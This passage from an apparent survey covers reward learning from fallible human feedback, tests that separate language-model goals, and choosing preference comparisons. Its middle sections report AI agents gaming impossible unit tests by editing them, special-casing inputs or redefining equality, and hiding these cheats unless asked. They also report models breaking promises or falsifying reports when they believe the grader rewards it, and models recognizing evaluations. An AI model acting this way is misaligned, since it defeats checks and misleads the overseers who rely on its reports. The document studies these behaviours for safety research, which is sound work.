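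Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander. After 9 to 18 practice games, the players still crashed often, and they steered as though the game ran more slowly than it did. When a program translated their button presses into the movements they seemed to expect, they crashed far less and landed on target more often. This is good evidence that real people have false beliefs about dynamics and that an algorithm can estimate those beliefs. But the program only helped the players land, and the researchers did not infer rewards from human play.

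The method assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same, which Reddy and colleagues consider reasonable for someone who has had some practice. Environment design makes this assumption less reasonable. If every demonstration takes place under new dynamics, the person is still learning while demonstrating, and beliefs estimated in one environment may be out of date in the next.

### Options that the person overlooked

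A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet next to it. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give this example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, which studies what happens when the learner is wrong about the options a person was choosing from.

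They used simulated people on four grids with lava and a goal. In each trial, the person chose from one set of paths while the learner assumed another. Most mismatches did no harm, since the median regret was zero in every category. The averages depended on whether the person could have chosen the best path:

| Best path | How the two sets differ | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | any difference | between −0.04 and 0.04 |
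| Only in the learner's set | the learner's set contains all of the person's options and more | 0.23 |
| Only in the learner's set | each set has options that the other lacks | 2.06 |

(Regret can be negative here because Freedman and colleagues measured it against a learner that knew the right set, and a wrong set sometimes leads to a better guess by luck.)

In the worst cases, the learner inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. Suppose the person can take only two paths, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. The learner assumes the person chose from a set containing that path and several shorter, safer ones, but not the path they rejected. The chosen path is the worst in that set, so the learner infers that the person prefers long paths with lava.

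Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers let the learner assume too many options rather than too few. That helps against the worst cases, but it is less useful in an unfamiliar environment, where people are likely to overlook the option the designer just added. In another of their simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, even though it was better to avoid the lava and never reach the goal. The learner assumed the person had considered the better path too, and the regret was 0.67.

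All of this concerns demonstrations, where the learner has to guess what else the person could have done. In a comparison, both options are on the screen. A designer who worries that players won't notice the coin on the left could show them a run to the coin and a run to the end of the level, and ask which is better.

### Wrong assumptions about noise

The learner in the coin example went wrong so quickly because it overestimated how often the players make the better move. If it had assumed that they do so 60% of the time, each step would have changed the odds by a factor of 1.5 instead of 19. Three steps to the right out of five would then have given "go right" a probability of only 0.6.

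Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulations, where overestimating people's reliability did much more harm than underestimating it. They also prove that after a mistake, the probability of the observed choice under the intended reward falls exponentially as the learner's assumed β rises. Their remedy is to calibrate β by assigning people a reward and measuring how well they pursue it.

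In one experiment, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards on a grid, with slippery controls that made the demonstrations difficult. The researchers treated one reward at a time as unknown and used the other four for calibration. Calibration improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly anyway. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could then avoid relying on the clumsy demonstrations.

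In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations whenever people were very unreliable, even if they were equally unreliable at both. Someone who picks almost at random from hundreds of paths will usually pick one that reveals little about the reward. But in a comparison, a learner can choose which two options to show so that either answer is useful.

Calibration did not help with simulated optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because the best-fitting β varied from one reward to another. No positive β can correct for a level that 60% of players misread, since every positive β implies that most players are right. Ghosal and colleagues also calibrated and tested people in the same kind of grid. A designer who measures people's reliability in familiar levels and then switches to unfamiliar ones will probably overestimate it, which is more harmful than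 underestimating it.

### People who teach

A person in an odd level may guess that someone wants to learn from their behavior and start teaching. For example, a walker who doesn't mind grass might step on it on purpose. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a learner should expect this. They used data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 online workers, who crossed a grid with three colors of tile. Each color was either safe or lost the worker two points. Some workers earned points only for their own walk. Others also earned points for how well another person did after watching them, and these workers were more likely to visit several safe colors and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly.

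The learner was least accurate when it expected teaching but the person wasn't teaching. Such a learner reads too much into ordinary behavior. If the person happens to stay on the pavement, the learner concludes that grass is forbidden, because a teacher who knew that grass was fine would have walked on it to show this.

Milli and Dragan prove that a learner that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher can never do better than one that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person. They first show that a learner that expects ordinary behavior does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, provided that teaching helps it at all. They then show that with an ordinary person, no other learner can do better than this one, because its expectations are correct.

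Even when people were trying to teach, the learner that expected ordinary behavior inferred their rewards slightly more accurately than the learner that expected teaching, though the difference was not significant. One reason may be that people teach in different ways. The model of teaching described only 70% of the teachers better than the model of ordinary behavior did. Mixing the two models predicted the teachers' moves far better but did not make the inferred rewards more accurate.

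Better predictions can even make the inferences worse. In an example with nine observations from the same paper, one model makes the observed behavior four times as probable as another, but it gives the nine correct explanations a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other model. (The paper misprints an exponent in the second number.) A designer should therefore test a model of human behavior on people with known goals, and check whether it recovers those goals as well as whether it predicts their moves.

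### Learning biases and making use of them

A learner can try to infer how a person plans instead of assuming a particular bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people across thousands of random grids, then used it to infer the reward from behavior. The 12 simulated people included optimal, shortsighted, overconfident and noisy planners. The scores below show how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward.

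| Learner | Optimal person | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal behavior | 98% | 72% |
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 67% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational behavior | 74% | 80% |
| Network trained on the person's own behavior in tasks with known rewards | 87% | 90% |

The network that learned from each person's behavior scored higher on average than the exact planner, whose score fell to 9% for a person whose only fault was Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit of learning a bias is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network, which is true for an optimal person.

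The method is still far from practical use. It needed 7,000 examples with known rewards, each showing what the person would do everywhere in a grid. When Shah and colleagues gave it neither known rewards nor a starting assumption that people plan well, it scored close to zero. The method also assumes that people plan the same way in similar environments, which the researchers call a strong assumption. It is hardest to defend when a designer has made an environment as different as possible from the others.

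A person's bias can help a learner infer their reward if the learner already knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated drivers with four possible rewards, so identifying the reward took 2 bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward, which revealed about 0.006 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, which revealed 1 bit. Shortsightedness made drivers with different rewards behave differently, as a new environment could have done.

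The same holds for the coin. Suppose the learner knows that 60% of the players who want the coin go right by mistake, while players who want to go right do so 95% of the time. A step left then multiplies the odds of "get the coin" by 0.4 / 0.05 = 8, and a step right multiplies them by only 0.6 / 0.95 = 0.63. The average change in log-odds is

0.4 × ln 8 + 0.6 × ln 0.63 = +0.56

compared with −0.59 for the learner that expects 5% errors. The players are as confused as before, but the learner now makes steady progress toward the intended reward.

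Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, however, could leave the learner with worse beliefs than ignoring the demonstrations would. The learner could often avoid this if it knew the type of bias, even without knowing its exact strength. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act shortsightedly when they demonstrate, but they haven't tested this, and it would give people one more unfamiliar thing to do. A designer might get much the same effect by telling the driver that the run will end after three steps.

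### Easier questions, explanations and practice

A robot learning how fast to move might ask whether a person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. The answer would halve the range of possible speeds, but hardly anyone could give it reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* shows that volume removal, the rule Sadigh and colleagues used for their driving questions, can favor such questions. Volume removal even gives two identical runs the highest possible score, because either answer seems to remove half of the candidates, while information gain gives them a score of zero.

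The researchers compared the two rules with 15 people in simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 people on a real robot. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions.

But in that study a question was hard if its two options were almost equally good. The strange coin level is hard because it confuses people. A learner that assumes a 5% error rate there would treat it as an easy question, so choosing questions by information gain won't avoid it until the learner's model includes the confusion.

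Telling people what the learner is uncertain about may also help. Someone who carries a coffee cup past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let the distance to the laptop vary, which makes it look as if they don't care about the distance. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were paying attention to them. It then names the feature, for instance by saying that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after no guidance or after watching the robot's behavior.

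This method leaves the environment unchanged, but an explanation could accompany a new one just as well. In the study by Hou and Eiben, only one of the 13 people who received uncertainty-driven requests realized that the robot was asking about situations where it lacked confidence. Explanations also carry a risk, because people who are asked about the laptop may keep further away from it than they otherwise would, or start teaching.

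Practice is the most obvious remedy, but researchers have hardly tested it. Many studies include a few minutes of practice, but none of the studies described here compared people who had practiced with people who had not. The Lunar Lander players and the joystick users both practiced first and still failed often. Practice in the designed environment itself would probably help more than practice with the controls in general, as long as the learner ignores what people do while they are getting used to the environment.

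### Choosing environments with human error in mind

Kasumba and colleagues came closest to combining one of these remedies with environment design. They based their redesigned grids on a model of real people's moves, but they inferred destinations, not rewards. Ghosal and colleagues and *Asking Easy Questions* let the learner choose its questions, but not the environment's dynamics. Nobody seems to have run a human study of a reward learner that chooses environments and accounts for how likely people are to misread them.

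One way to build such a learner is to penalize unfamiliarity:

score = information gain − λ × unfamiliarity

*Asking Easy Questions* provides a template: it subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops asking when even the best question's penalty exceeds its gain. ReQueST similarly prefers realistic runs, but it measures realism by the likelihood a predictive model assigns to a run, not by how familiar the run is to a person. As in ReQueST, λ would probably need tuning for each task. Penalizing unfamiliarity would also rule out environments that are strange but easy to understand.

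Measuring the confusion directly takes more work but is more accurate. Before using a new level, a designer could assign goals to a few players, telling some to get the coin and others to reach the end. If nine out of ten reach their assigned goal, the designer can be fairly confident that most players understand the level, since a result that good would have only a 1% chance if half of them misread it. The learner can then use the measured error rate instead of the assumed one. With 40% errors in both directions, one demonstration in the strange level provides only 0.03 bits, compared with 0.71 at 5% errors. The learner would then choose the mildly unusual level, which provides 0.28 bits, without any penalty. The test somewhat underestimates confusion, because a player told to get the coin will look for it.

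Sometimes no familiar environment can reveal which reward people intend. For example, two rewards may differ only in what an agent should do in an emergency that nobody has experienced. To distinguish them, the designer has to include the emergency and make it easier to understand, either by building up to it gradually or by letting people judge recorded responses instead of acting under pressure.

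## Test scenarios that separate the possible goals of language-model agents

A designed environment can also reveal the goal of an agent that has finished training. The tester knows the intended goal and has to find out whether the agent has it. Goal recognition design addresses a similar problem, but its observer works from a short list of possible goals, and no complete list exists of the goals a language model could have learned in training.

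### A driver's test for values

Brown and colleagues call this kind of check *value alignment verification*. They define an agent as aligned in an environment if its policy loses at most a small amount ε of the person's reward, whatever state it starts from.

Brown and colleagues show how to build an exact alignment test for an agent that perfectly maximizes a reward that is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. In every state, the tester compares the best actions under their own reward with the worse ones. Each comparison gives a constraint on the agent's weights, like those that Larian and colleagues derive from feedback. An agent whose weights satisfy every constraint is aligned. Most constraints usually follow from a few others, so the tester needs to check only those few.

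One of their examples is an island where reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, each step on land gives −1 and each step into the water gives −50. The tester only needs to ask whether the agent would rather finish at the goal than keep walking on land, and whether it would rather walk on land than in water. The agent must strictly prefer the first option in both cases, because an agent with a reward of zero everywhere would accept the right path but might equally well walk into the water.

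Checking a reward can take far fewer environments than learning it. In the binary search described earlier, the learner needed seven tasks to find that a state was worth about 0.37. A tester who already expects 0.37 needs only two tasks. The agent should stay if the job's reward is −0.36 and leave if it is −0.38. An agent that does both must value the state between 0.36 and 0.38. Brown and colleagues prove more generally that two specially built environments are enough to verify an agent for every environment with the same states and intended reward. The tester has to see the agent's complete policy in both.

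A tester who can only watch single actions can never be certain, because the agent might act differently the next time it reaches the same state. Brown and colleagues also built approximate tests for simulated driving. They asked a person to compare pairs of trajectories, then gave the agent some of the same comparisons. With a simulated person, the best tests made no mistakes, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was right 72% of the time.

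Language models don't fit the theory well because they have no known list of reward features and weights, their behavior varies with the wording of a request, and their stated preferences may differ from their actions. Researchers therefore build situations in which two goals would lead to different actions, and count how often the model takes each action.

### Unit tests that contradict the instructions

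Programmers check code with *unit tests*, short programs that run the code on an example and compare the result with the expected one. If the tests are correct, an agent whose goal is to follow the written specification will write much the same code as one whose goal is to pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates the two goals by making the tests wrong.

The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects. A language model altered the tests in one of two ways. In a *one-off* task, it changed one expected value, so that a function that should return 4 for some input has to return 5. In a *conflicting* task, it kept the original test and added the contradictory one, so the same call has to return both 4 and 5. This produced 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and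 349 SWE-bench tasks of each type.

The instructions tell the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicts the specification. But the agent can still edit the test files, and after a failed submission it sees which tests failed and can try again. Since no correct solution passes, Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating.

The designers ran the altered SWE-bench tests on both the known correct solution and the unrepaired code, and dropped any task where either one passed. This check can't catch a test file that doesn't run at all, because that also fails both times. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that the alteration had broken the test file in 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones, for example by stopping it from compiling. About one SWE-bench task in six is faulty in a way the designers did not intend, so the cheating rates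 for SWE-bench are less exact than they look.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and o3 on 39%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. In the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also used subtler methods. Some wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected answer (*special-casing*). Others counted how many times the test had called a function and changed the answer on the second call, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

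Zhong and colleagues found that stricter instructions helped a lot on the simpler tasks but only a little on SWE-bench. There, letting the agent stop and flag the task for a person worked much better for OpenAI's models, but not for Claude Opus 4.1.

| Change | Model | Conflicting tasks from | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
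| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task and stop | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task and stop | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

Hiding the tests also reduced cheating to nearly zero, but it lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. The drop in cheating isn't evidence that the agents had a better goal, since an agent can hardly target a test it hasn't seen. Making the test files read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from special-casing the tests.

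### Results for models from 2026

Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the LiveCodeBench tasks to three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 60, always by special-casing. None of the models passed a conflicting task. In 16 of the 55 cheats that Ghosh analyzed, the agent put the special case in the first version of its code, before running any test, so cheating was not always a last resort.

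Anthropic uses its own impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt warned against cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without the warning and 37.5% with it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used similar problems to study agents that can see each other's work. When working alone, 7% of agents based on gpt-5.6-luna cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat. A model that rarely cheats alone may therefore cheat more often in a team.

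A test can also add a tempting shortcut to a task that the agent could solve honestly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) does this with machine-learning tasks, for instance by leaving near-copies of the test examples in the training data. Judged by their final solutions, agents took the shortcut between 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) and 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the time. A warning in the prompt lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. These rates are harder to interpret than those from impossible tasks, because an agent might use leaked data without noticing but is unlikely to special-case a test by accident. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach beyond coding to mathematical research, office work and visual tasks.

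### Changing what the model believes about its grader

During training, a *grader* (usually an automated process) scores a language model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the developers behaves the same as one that tries to score well with the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compare this to the agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin. To separate the two goals, they keep the task the same and change what the model believes the grader rewards.

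They begin with two copies of the model. One learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and the other learns the reverse. The styles are harmless ones, such as single or double quotation marks. To instill each belief, a language model writes about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, and the copy trains on them. The documents describe what the grader and the users like, but never show a model acting on it. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

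gap = (share of style A when the grader prefers A) − (share of style A when the grader prefers B)

If the first copy uses style A in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in favor of the grader. A model that always uses style A out of habit has a gap of zero, and a model that follows the users has a negative gap. (For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert the shares to log-odds, so that shares near 0% or 100% don't hide a difference.)

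The opposing preferences matter because an earlier version of the method changed beliefs about only one party at a time. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must want that style too and adopted it, so the researchers couldn't tell whom it was trying to please.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose goals they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible, but the check was still not a complete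 success.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

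A further experiment replaced the harmless styles with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
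|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. Before it saw any documents, the late version had broken its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It may already have assumed that its grader cared only about finished tasks. It seems to have been honest in the other condition because it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a scenario where the model could succeed by falsifying reports to a regulator.

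The method also detected a tendency that Højmark and colleagues had not trained into the models themselves. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

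The result for o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The researchers expect more training to strengthen the tendency, because serving the grader earns a high score in almost any environment. They also found models often failed to recall the documents during more complex tasks, so a gap near zero could mean that a model isn't trying to satisfy the grader, or only that it failed to recall the documents.

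### Several motives for the same act

An agent that passes an impossible test has not put the specification first, but it could have several motives. It may want the tests to pass, or want a high score from whoever grades it. It may also be trying to help the user and have assumed that the test was newer than the specification. All three motives lead to special-casing, so these tasks don't show which one the agent has.

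Conflicting tasks make it less likely that a model cheated because it misunderstood, since no reading of a specification allows the same call to return both 4 and 5. GPT-5's 54% cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks is therefore harder to explain as a misunderstanding than its 76% rate on the one-off tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of the one-off tasks and none of the conflicting ones. This could mean that it was sincerely trying to do what the user wanted, or only that it had no way to cheat on the conflicting tasks, since, as Ghosh points out, a single special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests.

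The wording of the instructions can also separate motives. Ghosh repeated 60 one-off tasks with one sentence added to Sonnet 5.5's prompt:

| Added sentence | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

The near-total drop in cheating under an explicit ban suggests that much of the cheating happened because the model did not realize, or did not consider, that the user would object. If the model had mainly wanted to pass the tests, the ban should have made little difference, unless the model expected the grader to enforce it. The notices about review and recording are also ambiguous. A helpful agent could take them as a hint about what the user wants, and an agent that wants a high score could take them as a warning that cheating won't work.

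In Vaid's experiments, adding one sentence to the instructions increased cheating. When the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence, although the instructions still forbade cheating. Some of the agents may have taken the sentence as permission. Because the prompt can change the cheating rate this much, a measured rate describes a model with a particular prompt, and testers have to vary the prompt to learn about the model's goal.

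Asking the agent for its motive is unreliable. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had not mentioned it unprompted in any of their 52 cheats. The UK AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have believed it was allowed.

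Each scenario also separates only the goals its designer had in mind. Højmark and colleagues compared the grader with three other parties, and they note that something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than any of the four.

### When the model recognizes the test

A test of a model's goals is much less informative if the model can detect that it is a test. The model might behave better because it predicts that someone will check, or worse because it predicts that its actions will have no real consequences.

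In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or an assessment. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

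These scores show what models can do when asked, which is probably more than they notice unprompted. In Ghosh's study, only 1 of 570 transcripts without a monitoring notice included a remark that the task looked like a test, but the transcripts left out the models' private reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such remarks extremely rare, and warns that models may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this warning. In all six models it examined, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity.

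It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes conflicting results. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. In another, doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. A model can also think about how someone will grade it without deciding whether it is in a test. OpenAI calls this *metagaming*, and searching the model's reasoning for the word "test" would miss some of it.

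The uncertainty matters most when the results are good. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and advises considering the result alongside the findings on test recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

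Designers can try to make tests harder to recognize by using more realistic scenarios. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking real conversations, removing the last response and letting the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that such conversations keep traces of the model that originally took part, which affect how test-like they seem even after the new model has rewritten the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations with a model from the same family as the one under test. Designers can also filter out scenarios that look artificial. According to Longterm Wiki, such a filter in the testing tool Petri 2.0 reduced recognition by 47.3%.

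Another approach is to change the model's internal activity so that it acts as though it were in real use. Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, and it then behaved in a test as it did with real users. Longterm Wiki describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing features related to fake or suspicious content raised misaligned behavior from 0% to between 1% and 9%. If those figures are right, the ordinary test made the model look slightly better behaved than it was.

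Højmark and colleagues used training documents rather than prompts partly because prompts can look like tests. When a prompt openly stated that the grader and the users wanted different things, gpt-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and did what the users wanted. Beliefs from training are less conspicuous, though the researchers worry that more capable models will notice those too.

Accidental mistakes may make the most realistic scenarios. One of the unaltered LiveCodeBench tasks in Ghosh's study happened to include a test that contradicted the task's description, and in three runs the agents made their code fit the test. Real software projects contain mistakes like this, and a designer could collect them instead of inventing new ones. The setting would still have to look like ordinary use, but the contradiction itself would not reveal that the agent was being evaluated.

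## Choosing tasks and comparisons to train language-model rewards

Tests can show that a finished model has learned the wrong goal, but developers would rather remove the ambiguity earlier, from the data they use to train the reward. For language models, most of this data consists of comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

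### Two reward models that fit the same comparisons

The usual link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry* model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula with two options. Training adjusts a neural network until it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Adding a constant to every score is harmless, but there is a more serious ambiguity when two traits usually occur together. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that reward models often give high scores for length or formatting because these traits are correlated with the preferred answers in the training data.

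Suppose the better answer in every training pair is correct and 400 words long, while the worse one is wrong and 100 words long. One reward model gives 3 points for a correct answer and ignores length. Another gives 1 point per 100 words and ignores correctness. Under both models, the better answer scores 3 points higher in every pair, so both predict the recorded choice with a probability of 95%. More pairs like these would not show which model is right. The table gives each model's probability that a person picks the first answer in a new pair.

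| First answer | Second answer | Model that scores correctness | Model that scores length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 words | Wrong, 100 words | 95% | 95% |
| Correct, 100 words | Wrong, 400 words | 95% | 5% |
| Correct, 200 words | Wrong, 200 words | 95% | 50% |

The pair in the second row separates the two models. If a person picks the short, correct answer, the odds in favor of the first model rise by a factor of 20. Keeping the length equal, as in the third row, also helps, but picking the correct answer there raises the odds by a factor of only 1.9, so it would take five such choices to match one from the second row.

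### Selecting which comparisons to label

A developer who doesn't know that length is the problem can't ask for the second row directly. In *active selection*, an algorithm searches a pool of unlabeled pairs for the ones whose labels would be most informative. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use Fisher information for this, as Bergerault and colleagues did for patrols. Each pair contributes the matrix

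p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

where p is the predicted probability that the first answer wins and d is the list of differences between the two answers' features. Their rule, *D-optimality*, looks for the batch of pairs whose matrices add up to the one with the largest determinant.

As with the patrols, the factor p(1 − p) is largest for close contests. Shen and colleagues compare an uneven contest to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The determinant is larger when the differences between answers vary in direction. In the example, the correct answer in every training pair is 300 words longer than the wrong one, so all the differences point in the same direction and the determinant is zero. Adding the pair with the short, correct answer and the long, wrong one makes the determinant positive. A version of the rule that counts the pairs already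 labeled would favor this pair, as long as the pool contains it and the features represent both length and correctness.

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models, not people, supplied the labels. With the same number of labels, D-optimality produced reward models that ranked answers more accurately, and its results varied less between runs. The paper plots this advantage as curves but doesn't summarize the gain over random selection in one number.

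Every method also learned faster when the pairs could include answers to different prompts. Comparisons within one prompt can't show whether a good answer to an easy question deserves more points than a mediocre answer to a hard one.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of selection rules, including random selection. Thirty language models answered each prompt, each rule picked two of the answers, and a language model judged which of the two was better. The researchers used these data to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model. The table shows the gains over the untrained starting model, which scored 0.290 on the reward-model benchmark and averaged 0.506 on four benchmarks for language models.

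| Rule for picking the two answers | Gain for the reward model | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| The least certain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two answers that may each be the best (DTS) | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues found that picking the least certain comparisons was no better than picking at random for the reward model, where they treat differences below 0.02 as noise, and worse for the language model. Picking pairs with a large gap in quality worked much better, and fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the researchers' own rules gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. They attribute this to the cleaner labels that clear differences produce.

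Two answers can differ clearly and still leave the intended reward ambiguous. If one answer is long and correct and the other is short and wrong, a preference for the first is consistent with rewarding either correctness or length. If the current reward model already rewards length instead of quality, a rule that selects pairs with large predicted reward gaps might keep choosing pairs that differ in length. An average benchmark score might not reveal this problem.

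*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from selecting comparisons for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The selection rule chose the prompts where the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in estimated reward. Automated judges, including versions of GPT-5, supplied the labels. The rule rarely improved on random pairs by more than chance, and each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

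Active selection did help one model, Gemma-2B. In the harmlessness task with one of the judges, random selection lowered that model's scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while active selection left them unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well.

These results don't rule out D-optimality. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, and its second step resembles a method that did worse than D-optimality in Shen and colleagues' experiments. That step also resembles DeltaUCB, which did well when 30 models wrote the answers. Large gaps may be more useful among answers from many models than among answers from one. All three studies used labels from models, so they don't show how much selection would save with human annotators, who may find the closest comparisons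 hard to judge.

Theory does not settle the matter either. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on the number of labels that depends on how difficult the problem is. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, warns that many selection rules rely on local approximations to the reward model whose quality nobody has fully studied.

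### Writing pairs that differ in one trait

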